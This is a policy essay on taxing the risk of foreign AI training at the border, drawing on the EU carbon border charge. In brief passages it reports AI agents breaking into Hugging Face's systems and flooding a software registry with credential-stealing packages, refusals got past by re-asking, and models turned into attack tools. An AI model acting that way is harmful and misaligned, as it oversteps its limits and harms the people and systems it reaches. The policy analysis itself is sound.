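Verification would have to begin earlier than it does for steel. A steelworks makes similar products every month, so a verifier who visits in March can learn a good deal about January. But by the time an AI model is on sale, the computers that trained it are doing other work, so someone has to keep records during training.

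Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could probably recognise a frontier training run and measure its computation from the billing records and basic hardware-use data they already have. But providers can't currently tell what data the developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A charge on computation therefore looks feasible, but a discount for safer training would need other evidence, such as tests of the finished model.

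Some developers own their data centres and would both keep the records and owe the charge, so Home would need an independent auditor for them. A foreign cloud provider would have to report to Home only if its own government required it or if it wanted to do business in Home. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called on American cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained highly capable models. Home would need reports from foreign providers about foreign customers, which is harder to arrange.

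If a developer refused to supply records, Home could use a default value. Suppose the default were 2 billion dollars of computation. A developer that had spent 1 billion could halve its charge by supplying its records, but one that had spent 3 billion would withhold them. The default therefore has to be high, as it is for steel, and developers will complain that it is unfair.

### Dividing up the training

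Each extra tonne of steel the German company imports causes a foreign plant to emit about 2 more tonnes of carbon dioxide. Similarly, each extra request from Home to a foreign model uses more computation, so a charge on foreign inference could follow the EU's method fairly closely. But an extra request doesn't lead to any more training, so to charge for training, Home needs a rule for dividing a fixed amount.

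Developers train with later sales in mind, so a per-request charge that rises with training can lead them to train less, even though the right charge might seem to be zero.

One rule is to charge a share of the tax equal to Home's share of the model's revenue. In the running example, the tax on the whole training run is 200 million dollars and a fifth of the model's sales are in Home, so the charge is 40 million. Home needs the developer's worldwide revenue, which for a large company usually appears in audited accounts. But revenue from one model can be hard to separate from the rest, especially when the company sells AI as part of a larger package. The developer of a free chatbot with millions of users in Home might also owe nothing.

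Dividing by tokens would count free users. If customers in Home account for a fifth of revenue and pay twice the average price per token, they account for only a tenth of tokens, and the charge is 20 million dollars. The same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages, so Home's share would depend partly on which language people speak there. Irwin and colleagues warn that providers can split the same text into more or fewer tokens, generate reasoning tokens that auditors can't see, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Developers could also lower the charge by exaggerating their token counts in other countries, where Home has little chance of checking.

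The simplest rule is a flat fee for market access, say 40 million dollars for every foreign frontier developer. Home wouldn't need any worldwide figures. But a developer that earned only 30 million dollars in Home would leave, and a large one would pay the fee and train as before.

| Rule | Charge | An extra dollar of training | Extra sales in Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue (a fifth) | $40 million | Adds 4 cents | Raise the charge |
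| Share of tokens (a tenth) | $20 million | Adds 2 cents | Raise the charge |
| Flat fee | $40 million | Adds nothing | Add nothing |
| Fee of 4 percent of training spending | $40 million | Adds 4 cents | Add nothing |

The last column matters because extra use causes no extra training. Let H be what the model earns in Home and F what it earns elsewhere. Using those earnings to stand for revenue, the charge in millions of dollars is

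200 × H ÷ (H + F)

In the earlier break-even example, H was 480 million and F was 1.92 billion. Another dollar earned in Home raises the charge by 6.7 cents, and another dollar earned abroad lowers it by 1.7 cents. This gives the developer a reason to raise its prices in Home. Higher prices lead people there to give up some useful requests but don't prevent any training.

A fee set at 4 percent of training spending avoids this problem, but it drives out developers with few customers in Home, much as the flat fee does. A charge based on revenue is probably the best of these options for a country that wants to keep small foreign sellers.

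All of them except the flat fee give a foreign developer some reason to train less. None gives it a reason to make the same training run safer, because they measure only computation. To do that, the charge has to depend on the run's expected harm. Suppose extra safety work would halve that harm from 200 million dollars to 100 million. If Home could assess the improvement, a charge apportioned by revenue would fall from 40 million to 20 million, so the developer would be willing to spend up to 20 million on the work. The work is worth 100 million to the world, so even a well-designed charge in one country gives too weak an incentive.

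### Who sends the money?

*Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes how countries collect VAT on services from abroad. A foreign company that sells to consumers registers in the customer's country and pays the tax there. More than 60 countries use this method for digital services and cheap goods ordered online. A business customer usually reports and pays the tax itself, an arrangement tax lawyers call a reverse charge. The tax usually depends on where the customer is.

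A reverse charge is easy for VAT because the customer only needs to know the price. A hospital that buys a foreign AI service doesn't know how much computation went into the model. Home could solve this by publishing a rate for each model every year. The developer in the example owes 40 million dollars on 480 million of earnings in Home, so its rate would be about 8.3 percent, and the hospital would add 8.3 percent of its bill to its tax return. Models without verified figures would get a high default rate.

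Home would have to change some VAT rules. Businesses can generally claim back the VAT on their purchases, which would cancel the risk charge for most business customers. Some countries don't ask fully taxable businesses to report imported services, because those businesses would claim back all the tax they paid. Their tax offices may therefore have no record of who buys foreign AI.

A foreign developer with no staff or property in Home might ignore the tax office. Home could then hold a business within its reach responsible for the charge, such as the cloud platform that offers the model or the reseller that bills the customer. VAT laws in some countries already treat online platforms as the seller. The EU plans something similar for its carbon border charge. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that, under a provisional deal of 1 December 2026,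 sellers will have to hand over certificates for all online and other distance sales of covered goods from July 2028. The aim is to stop sellers from splitting large deliveries into small parcels to escape the charge.

Large developers would probably register anyway. In 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed states to require sales tax from sellers with no physical presence in the state, and revenue immediately rose, but only modestly. Hebous and colleagues note that this is consistent with many large online sellers having paid the tax before the ruling. It would be much harder to collect the charge from a small foreign company that takes payment directly from customers.

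Customers in Home would probably bear part of the charge. Several countries have put digital services taxes on the revenue of large online companies. Hebous and colleagues find that these taxes are associated with lower imports of digital services, which suggests that sellers raised their prices. If AI sellers did the same, the charge would reduce the use of foreign AI in Home, perhaps by more than it reduced training abroad.

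### Renting computers abroad

A company in Home could also rent a foreign data centre, train its own model there and bring back the weights. It would be buying computation rather than a finished AI service, so Home would need a separate charge.

The reverse charge could work here too. The company would add 20 percent of its rental bill to its tax return, or 200 million dollars for a 1 billion dollar run, the same as if it had trained in Home. It would owe the full amount because the customer for all the computation is in Home. When the company later sells the model there, Home should credit this payment to avoid taxing the same training twice. As with a residence tax, Home would also have to count computers that the company's foreign subsidiaries rent.

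A private individual's self-published proposal for the United Kingdom would instead tax the electricity that computing uses in Britain and put a customs duty on data from computing abroad, at twice the equivalent domestic rate. Its purpose is to raise revenue and bring computing to Britain rather than to reduce AI risk.

The amount of data that crosses the border is a poor measure of the training that went into a model. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each is a 2-terabyte file. To collect 200 million dollars when that file crossed the border, Britain would have to charge 100 million dollars per terabyte. At that rate, someone who streamed a 2-gigabyte film from abroad would owe 200,000 dollars. No country had put customs duties on digital transmissions when Hebous and colleagues published their paper in July 2026.

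### AI inside other products

A foreign accounting program might use an AI model to read invoices, and a foreign car might use one to answer the driver. If Home charges only for AI sold on its own, foreign companies can avoid the charge by building the AI into another product.

The EU has the same problem with steel, because importers can avoid the carbon charge by buying foreign products made from it, such as screws and metal furniture. The December deal extends the charge to 417 types of product from 2028. SteelOrbis reports that a product qualifies only if carbon costs are at least 5 percent of its total cost, imports make up at least 10 percent of the EU market and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes. On average, these products are almost 80 percent steel and aluminium.

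Under the 5 percent test, most software with some AI in it would be exempt. If AI makes up a tenth of the accounting program's cost, a charge of 8.3 percent on the AI adds only about 0.8 percent to the total. AI would have to make up about 60 percent of the cost to reach the limit. This seems a sensible limit to start with, because it would cover a chatbot that a foreign company had repackaged under another name without making every car importer investigate its suppliers' software.

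Home also has to avoid charging for the same AI several times. Suppose a reseller in Home buys an AI service for 100 dollars and sells it to a software company for 120, which uses it in a product that it sells to a bank for 150. A charge of 8.3 percent on every sale comes to about 31 dollars, compared with 8.3 dollars on the first sale alone. VAT avoids this by letting each business claim back the tax on its purchases. Home can't do that with a risk charge without exempting business use, so it should charge only the first sale and let later sellers show proof that the charge was paid.

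### Selling Home the safe model

Foreign developers could reduce the charge without reducing risk by selling a safer model in Home and a more dangerous one everywhere else. Suppose a developer has trained a large model with 200 million dollars of expected harm and a smaller one with 10 million. If it sells the large model in Home and makes a fifth of its sales there, it owes a fifth of the expected harm, or 40 million dollars. If it instead sells the smaller model only in Home and the large one only abroad, it owes the smaller model's full expected harm, which is 10 million dollars. People in Home would still face nearly the same danger from a loss of control over the large model or from a foreign customer misusing it.

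In carbon policy, this is called resource shuffling. Power companies outside California can assign their clean electricity to buyers in the state and sell their dirty electricity elsewhere, as the economists Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant have studied. Steelmakers with both clean and dirty plants can likewise export their clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes two remedies that EU institutions proposed before the December deal. For high-risk goods and countries, member states' governments wanted importers to prove that no harmful shuffling had occurred. The European Parliament wanted to use national default values from the start. The deal includes measures against shuffling, but the EU hasn't yet published the full text.

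Shuffling would be easier for AI than for steel. A steelmaker can send Europe only as much clean steel as its clean plants produce, and the Parliament's plan compares that capacity with export volume to find suspicious cases. The same comparison would reveal very little about an AI developer, because it can copy one safe model as often as it likes.

Home could instead add up the expected harm from all the developer's models and charge for a fifth of the total. In the example that is a fifth of 210 million dollars, or 42 million, whichever model the developer sells in Home. Developers could try to avoid the charge by putting the dangerous model in a sister company, so the calculation would have to cover the whole corporate group. A default charge for each country would be simpler, but a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one from the same country and gain nothing by improving.

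Some shuffling is harmless or even useful. If the main danger is that a chatbot encourages its users to hurt themselves, offering a safer version in Home protects people there, which is part of the charge's purpose.

### Refunding the tax on exports

A full border adjustment also refunds the tax on exports, which makes the tax a destination tax. Home's developer makes four fifths of its sales abroad, so it would get back $160 million of the $200 million it pays.

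The refund would help the developer compete abroad, but it would undo most of the tax. The developer would still train in Home, with the same risk of a disaster if it lost control of the model during training, and would have much less reason to cut back. Refunding a carbon price on exported steel has the same problem, because the emissions from making the steel have already happened. CBAM gives no such refund, but every two years the Commission must check whether European exporters are losing business to producers with no similar carbon price, and propose a remedy where appropriate.

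A refund could still reduce world risk if it brought work back from much more dangerous foreign developers. This reverses the test for whether a tax backfires. If the refund lowers training abroad by 30 cents for every dollar it adds in Home, it reduces world risk only if foreign training is more than 3.3 times as risky per dollar as training in Home.

The case for a refund is stronger when the harm happens only where the customer is. If Home taxes chatbots because they may hurt their users, it has less reason to tax those sold abroad, and the importing country can impose its own charge.

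## What can a border charge do about models that are free to download?

A border charge can do almost nothing about a model that someone in Home downloads and runs on their own computers. Home could still charge the cloud companies that run such models for paying customers. A moderate charge probably wouldn't push many customers towards open-weight models, but these models are improving and spreading so fast that even year-old estimates may be too low.

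### No bill to charge

The charge on paid services is 8.3 percent of the bill, so a hospital in Home that downloads an open-weight model for free owes nothing. There isn't really an importer to charge either, because the file may come from a website in a third country or from a colleague's hard drive. Once one copy is in Home, anyone can make more, which they can't do with smuggled steel.

The hospital then runs the model on its own machines. The developer doesn't know how often the hospital uses it, so it can't report the number to Home.

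### How good the free models are

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones (models available only through their developers' services) by four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open and closed models looks somewhat wider for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer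 figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from different tests, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. But it warns that people often run the private tests through outside hosts, which may run the models badly and so exaggerate the gap.

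Most of the leading publishers of open models are Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google publish open models too, but keep their best ones closed. Alibaba has also kept some strong models closed, so the supply of good open models depends on a few companies that could stop releasing them.

### How much people use them

Open models had a small share of the market in 2025. According to MIT Sloan, a study by Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for nearly 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. OpenRouter lets customers reach many models through one interface and handles about 1 percent of world spending on inference.

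Their share has since grown quickly on at least one similar service. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open models rose from 11 percent of tokens in April to 36 percent in July, when they accounted for 8.6 percent of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that their share of tokens had reached 62 percent by 22 August, but cautions that one service doesn't represent the whole market.

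These figures cover models that customers use through a commercial service, and Home could charge for much of that use. They leave out models run on people's own machines, which a border charge can't reach.

### Would the charge make customers switch?

AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The table adds the 8.3 percent charge from the running example. It also adds the charge for a one in 5,000 chance of disaster. That charge would be 400 million dollars on 480 million of earnings, or 83.3 percent. The table assumes customers pay the whole charge.

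| Closed model | Cost per task | With 8.3% charge | With 83.3% charge | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $16.43 | $27.81 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $13.54 | $22.92 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

A customer who already pays $15.17 when GLM-5.2, a rough equivalent, costs $6.12 is unlikely to switch over another $1.26. The higher charge would raise the saving from switching from about $9 to almost $22, and many more customers would presumably switch.

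The open models' prices are for their developers' own paid services, and Home could apply the border charge to those too. To avoid the charge, a customer has to run the model on its own machines or find a host that the charge doesn't cover. Running the model may cost the customer more than $6.12 a task if its machines sit idle most of the day.

Data from 2025 also suggest that customers don't switch easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet had less than 30 percent of tokens. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimated that when the price of one group of a company's models rises by 1 percent, use of a rival group of the same kind, open or closed, rises by about 0.13 percent on average,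 while use of a rival group of the other kind rises by less than 0.01 percent.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) attributes this loyalty partly to switching costs and partly to customers' need for a supplier they can hold accountable. But Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and three quarters of its larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Vercel describes GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as the first open models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models. Lisk's data end in February 2026, before either model came out.

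### Where Home could collect

| Who pays | What Home would catch | What it would miss | Cost to researchers and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Publishers that also do business in Home | Publishers that don't | A university could owe tax on a model that earns nothing |
| The download site | Downloads from well-known sites | Other sites and all later copies | A student pays as much as a bank |
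| The cloud company | Models it runs for customers | Models on customers' own machines | Dearer computing, but little paperwork |
| The business user | Large firms with auditors | Individuals, criminals and firms that don't report | Small firms have to record their own use |
| The owner of the chips | Large private data centres | Home computers running smaller models | Scientists pay for harmless work or have to prove that it is harmless |

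Home could charge the developer, which knows how much computation the training took, but a charge on that computation would be small. Epoch AI estimates that several open models from 2025 and early 2026 each took 4 to 6 trillion trillion operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 66 trillion trillion, though it labels that figure speculative. If Home exempted models below 10 trillion trillion operations to protect universities, it would exempt all of those open models too.

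A charge on each download, collected at the download site, would bear little relation to how much the model is used. To collect 40 million dollars from 10,000 downloads, Home would have to charge 4,000 dollars for each one. A user who asked the model a single question would pay as much as one who used it to serve a million customers.

The cloud company looks like the best place to collect the charge, because it already measures use and sends bills. The charge should be a fixed sum per token rather than a percentage of the bill. At 8.3 percent, Home would collect about $1.04 on the Opus 4.5 task and 2 cents on the DeepSeek task, even though AISI found the two models about equally capable on short cyber tasks.

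The number of companies that run models for customers grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Home would therefore have many small sellers to register. Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI companies above a revenue threshold, to protect small domestic firms. A similar threshold for cloud companies would give customers a reason to move to hosts below it.

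*The business user and its chips.* A company that runs an open model on its own machines could report its use in its tax return, but a tax inspector would have little to check the figure against, because no cloud company stands between the user and the government. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their token tax and suggest monitoring the hardware. Governments could keep an international register of advanced chips, and chips could carry tracking mechanisms or secure components that produce evidence of what they have run. Irwin and colleagues present these as research questions and say governments would also need a way to find out which companies use AI labour.

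Even a complete register of advanced chips would not cover home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If Epoch's pattern holds, people could run models with similar cyber ability at home in 2027.

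### Should open models be exempt?

One argument for an exemption is that a publisher earns nothing directly from a free download, so it may have no income with which to pay a charge. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that training has large sunk costs, and that closed developers earn fees for tokens and subscriptions.

Much of the benefit of open models goes to people other than the developer. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt an open model to their own needs and rely on it not to change. Researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights, as one of AISI's own teams does. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) ranks models by how much they resemble public goods, and open models rank highest under almost any weighting of its criteria. By Pigou's logic, benefits like these would justify a lower tax or even a subsidy.

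The main argument against an exemption is that nobody can recall released weights. If a paid service turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. None of this works on copies that other people hold, and users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about 1,000 dollars each, before users had received the updates.

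The two sides disagree most about whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers can change tactics much faster than a hospital can change its defences.

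Delangue's example shows that even the most capable open models have defensive uses, but it doesn't answer the point about speed. An exemption for models that do badly on tests of dangerous abilities would therefore make more sense than one for all open models. It would spare most academic work without rewarding developers for publishing dangerous models. A leading developer wouldn't give away a model that earns 480 million dollars in Home to avoid a charge of 40 million, but a developer with few paying customers might.

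For the models that remain taxable, Home would have to impose the charge at release and set it to cover all the harm the copies might ever do, because it couldn't raise the charge later if a model proved more dangerous than expected. If the publisher has no business in Home, even a well-designed charge would go unpaid.

### How much leakage?

Lisk's model gives a rough estimate of how much use would move to open models. Lisk assumes that if all closed models become more expensive together, the users who leave spread across the alternatives in proportion to each alternative's size. Open models received 21 of every 100 tokens in Lisk's final data. Lisk also assumes that the alternatives outside the data, including not using AI, are equivalent to another 100 tokens. Open models would then gain 21 of every 121 tokens that closed models lost, or about 18 percent.

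With Vercel's July share of 36 percent, the result is 26 percent. It rises to 42 percent if the outside alternatives are half as large, a case Lisk also considers. Even 42 percent could be too low, because the outside alternatives include closed models that customers buy directly from developers, and the charge would raise their prices too.

Perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the paid use that the charge discourages would move to open models. At a rate of 8.3 percent, the total would still be small, because Lisk's estimates imply that closed models would lose only about 1 percent of their use. If Home also charged cloud companies, only use on customers' own machines would go untaxed, and none of these studies measures how large that is.

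Much less training would leak this way. Extra downloads in Home bring Moonshot or DeepSeek no direct revenue to spend on their next models, and Home can apply the border charge to the paid services they sell there.

The risk from use could leak more than the use itself, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. But someone planning an attack might well choose an open model even without a tax, and that choice wouldn't count as leakage.

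## How should foreign safety rules and taxes count against the charge?

Home should deduct any comparable tax that a foreign developer has already paid, and it should charge less for a model that independent assessors find safer. It shouldn't exempt a whole country just because that country has a safety law. None of the AI laws in the EU, California, New York, Illinois or China looks strong enough to justify such an exemption.

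### What the EU deducts

The EU's carbon border charge gives credit only for payments. Article 9, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), lets an importer hand over fewer certificates to account for a carbon price "effectively paid" abroad. The importer has to subtract any rebate, keep proof of payment and have the documents certified by a person independent of both the importer and the foreign government.

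The European Commission issued the detailed rules in November 2026. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that they recognise carbon-pricing schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The Commission can assess and add more, according to Báo Mới's *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả*. But an exporter from a recognised country doesn't automatically get a deduction. In China's case, only permits that a company paid for can count, not those it received for free (Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026)).

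In the running example, a foreign developer owes Home 40 million dollars on a training run that cost 1 billion. Suppose the country where it trained the model taxed the run at 12.5 percent, or 125 million dollars. A fifth of the model's sales are in Home, so Home credits a fifth of that tax, 25 million, against the charge, and the developer owes the remaining 15 million. If the foreign government then refunded 20 million of the 25 million, the credit would fall to 5 million and the developer would owe 35 million.

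Disguised refunds are harder to detect than open ones. Boute (2024), in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries*, points out that the EU deducts compensation only if it lowers the carbon price itself, which a general subsidy for fossil fuels may not do. A foreign government could likewise tax training and offset the tax by selling the data centre cheap electricity.

The EU also requires a foreign scheme to cover goods sold in the foreign country as well as exports. Home would need the same condition, because otherwise the foreign government could tax only the fifth of the run that relates to sales in Home. It would then collect the 40 million dollars that Home would have collected, and its developer's total bill wouldn't change.

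A second developer has paid no tax but has spent 25 million dollars on safety audits that its government requires. Under a price-only rule, it gets no deduction and owes the full 40 million.

### Equal cost or lower risk?

Critics of the EU's rule say it discriminates against countries that cut emissions with standards and bans instead of prices. They also say it pushes those countries towards carbon markets that may not suit their institutions.

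Boute thinks the complaint is partly wrong. If a foreign standard reduces a steelworks' measured emissions, the importer needs fewer certificates, so the EU already counts the regulation's effect on emissions. It doesn't count what the regulation cost, which Boute considers defensible because there is no established method for converting standards into an equivalent carbon price.

This defence doesn't apply to a charge on computation, which stays at 40 million dollars however safe the run is. It would apply if Home charged for expected harm, because the charge would then be lower for a safer run, as it is for a cleaner steelworks.

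Deducting the cost of the audits would be a mistake if the aim is to reduce risk. Until the deduction used up the 40 million dollars, audits would effectively cost the developer nothing, and a useless audit would save it as much as a good one. If an audit did lead to a safer model, the assessed charge would already be lower, so deducting the audit's cost as well would count the same work twice.

The argument for crediting taxes is also weaker than it looks, because Home could refuse the credit without overcharging for the harm. The first developer paid 125 million dollars abroad. If Home added its full 40 million, the total would be 165 million, less than the 200 million of expected harm. That could change if other countries added charges of their own.

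The better reason for the credit is that it makes a tax on the run easier for foreign governments to adopt. For each dollar a foreign government collects from the developer by taxing the run, the credit reduces Home's charge by 20 cents, until the credit reaches 40 million dollars. ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, describes a similar expectation that the EU's crediting rules will lead more countries to price carbon.

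Boute would go further and count some indirect carbon prices, such as fuel taxes. The AI equivalent might be a tax on data-centre electricity. If power accounts for 50 million of the billion dollars, a 10 percent electricity tax adds 5 million, and Home's share is 1 million. Home could reasonably deduct that 1 million from the charge, but then it should also subtract electricity subsidies from the deduction.

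### Three designs

Home could give credit for tax paid, recognise a whole country's rules as equivalent to its own, or set a lower rate for a developer whose model does well in an agreed assessment. The table applies each design to four foreign developers that would otherwise owe 40 million dollars, assuming that Home recognises only the country that requires audits and that an assessment measures expected harm correctly. The last three columns show what Home would charge.

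| Foreign developer | Expected harm of its run | Credit for tax paid | Country recognition | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $25 million in tax on its sales in Home | $200 million | $15 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Fixed problems that required audits found | $120 million | $40 million | 0 | $24 million |
| Went through required audits and changed nothing | $200 million | $40 million | 0 | $40 million |
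| Made the same fixes without any law | $120 million | $40 million | $40 million | $24 million |

The tax credit treats the last three developers alike. Country recognition does worse, because under it the developer that changed nothing pays zero and the one that acted voluntarily pays the full charge. Only the assessment separates the safer runs from the others, and it can be combined with a tax credit.

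Home should assess the risk first and then subtract the foreign tax. Suppose a developer has cut its expected harm by 40 percent, to 120 million dollars, and has paid 25 million in foreign tax on its sales in Home. Its charge for Home's share of the harm is 24 million, so it owes nothing more. If Home subtracted the tax first and then applied the 40 percent reduction, the developer would owe another 9 million, although it had already paid more than Home's share.

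*Whole-country recognition* has two advantages. Home needs to examine only one set of laws, and the foreign government gets a large reward for qualifying. If a country has five developers that each owe 40 million dollars a year, qualifying could save them a total of 200 million a year.

The EU's carbon border regulation, CBAM (EUR-Lex), exempts goods from countries that have joined the EU's carbon market or fully linked their own to it, as long as exporters get no rebates beyond those the EU allows. Firms in linked markets face the same carbon price, so the EU can check equivalence fairly easily. Equivalence is harder to check between two safety laws because there is no price to compare. Developers under the same law can also differ greatly, as Anthropic and xAI do in the Future of Life Institute's grades. If whole countries were exempt, a careless developer could move its legal residence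 to one of them to avoid the charge.

*The assessed rate* still gives too weak an incentive when Home acts alone. If the fixes in the table cost 25 million dollars, the developer would spend more on them than the 16 million it would save in Home. Two countries of Home's size offering the same discount would together save it 32 million, enough to cover the cost.

### Risk-weighted permits

The published proposal closest to an assessed rate uses permits instead of a charge. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* describes a regulator that would cap the computation available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would influence how many permits a run needs, and a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer per unit of computation than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties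 would deter cheating.

Groups of countries could also accept each other's audits. If an audit cost 2 million dollars and ten countries each demanded their own, a developer would pay 20 million, more than the discount in Home is worth. If the countries all accepted one audit, it would pay 2 million. But the developer would then look for the most lenient auditor in the group, which brings back much of the problem with recognising whole countries. To guard against this, Home could retest a sample of the models that other countries had passed.

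Under a cap, mistakes in the risk weights can raise total risk substantially. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and a normal run needs one per unit of computation. If evaluators decide that every developer has halved its risk, each unit needs half a permit and the same cap allows 200 units. Total risk stays the same if the evaluators are right, but rises by 60 percent if risk per unit has fallen by only a fifth.

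Christoph's article is an opinion piece with no model or estimates. Christoph acknowledges that computation isn't the same as harm and that developers might split runs to stay below the threshold, but argues that regulators already manage such problems in banking. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and they have gamed the risk weights.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) uses the same comparison and accepts that banking's risk weights are imperfect. It considers them useful because they require someone to make and document an estimate, tie it to particular controls and let outsiders review it. Its remedies for gaming include standard tables of risk factors and audit rights for third parties. For an AI charge, standard tables would make it harder for a developer to argue its way to a low rate, but they would go out of date quickly.

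### The laws that might earn credit

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state laws and bills with the EU's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments. It finds four recurring duties: to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the model's dangers and take steps to reduce them. The table lists the main additional duties and includes China's rules.

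| Rules | Further duties | Status at the end of 2026 | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents and secure the model | In force | The European Commission enforces the rules; the Act doesn't mandate outside evaluations |
| California's S.B. 53 | Report critical safety incidents and summarise risks from internal use | In force | The state receives reports; outside audits are optional |
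| New York's RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Outside audits are optional |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Undergo an outside audit | Approved by June 2026 | Outside auditors |
| China's generative AI rules | Pass a security assessment, register public services and label AI content | In force | Regulators review services |

New York's start date comes from Mondaq. China's rules date from 2023, and labelling requirements were added later. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public, so they leave out models that a company uses only internally. Zhang Linghan notes that China also doesn't require regular adversarial testing.

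CSIS observes that the American proposals that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already did. Recognising such a law would mostly reward developers for things they were already doing. The United States has no federal law of this kind. A presidential order in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, so recognising "American rules" would mean recognising the laws of a few states.

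The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these laws can miss. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the company may not have had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident seems to count property damage only if it is physical. The Commission reads the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading doesn't bind companies or courts. The break-in involved a model that OpenAI released that month, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In LawAI's view, the internal model couldn't have triggered the reporting duty on its own.

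OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of them tried to steal users' credentials.

California's law is weaker on this point. A developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so LawAI expects that the law often won't cover incidents like the July break-in. A required report needs only a short description, and the law doesn't let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation. The law also covers only models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations, a threshold well above Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

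A developer could comply with all these laws and do little about the dangers of testing models and using them internally. But the resulting documents would make Home's own assessment cheaper. An Illinois audit could be especially useful if the auditor examined the developer's internal systems.

### Laws that exist only on paper

A government that wanted to save its developers 200 million dollars a year could pass a strict law and never enforce it. Home would struggle to prove the lack of enforcement from outside, and withdrawing recognition would start a diplomatic quarrel. The EU's treatment of Chinese carbon permits suggests a partial answer. Home could recognise that the foreign system exists but count only what each company did under it.

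Under company-level assessment, a developer gets no credit for an unenforced law, and a careful developer in a country without a law can still get the lower rate. But this depends on good audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that rules requiring audits can encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones. If passing saves a developer $16 million and the audit costs $2 million, the developer has a strong reason to hire a lenient auditor. Home should therefore choose the auditor, even if the developer pays.

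Home also needs a penalty for false claims. If random checks catch one false claim in four, a developer that wrongly gets the $16 million discount must lose more than $64 million when caught, or cheating will be profitable on average. It would have to repay the $16 million and pay a fine of more than $48 million.

An assessor also needs access to the company itself, because tests of a finished model don't show how the company supervises the agents doing its own research. A foreign government might forbid its developers to let Home's auditors inside. Those developers would then have to pay the default rate, even if they were careful. Home could reduce the problem by accepting an auditor that both governments trusted.

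Cost is the main obstacle for small developers. A start-up that owes Home $1 million won't buy a $2 million audit to save $400,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small companies might abandon products if they can't manage even a basic audit. Home could use some of the charge's revenue to pay for small developers' assessments, much as Christoph would use revenue from permit auctions to build up auditing in countries that lack it.

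## Would trade law allow the charge, and would other countries retaliate?

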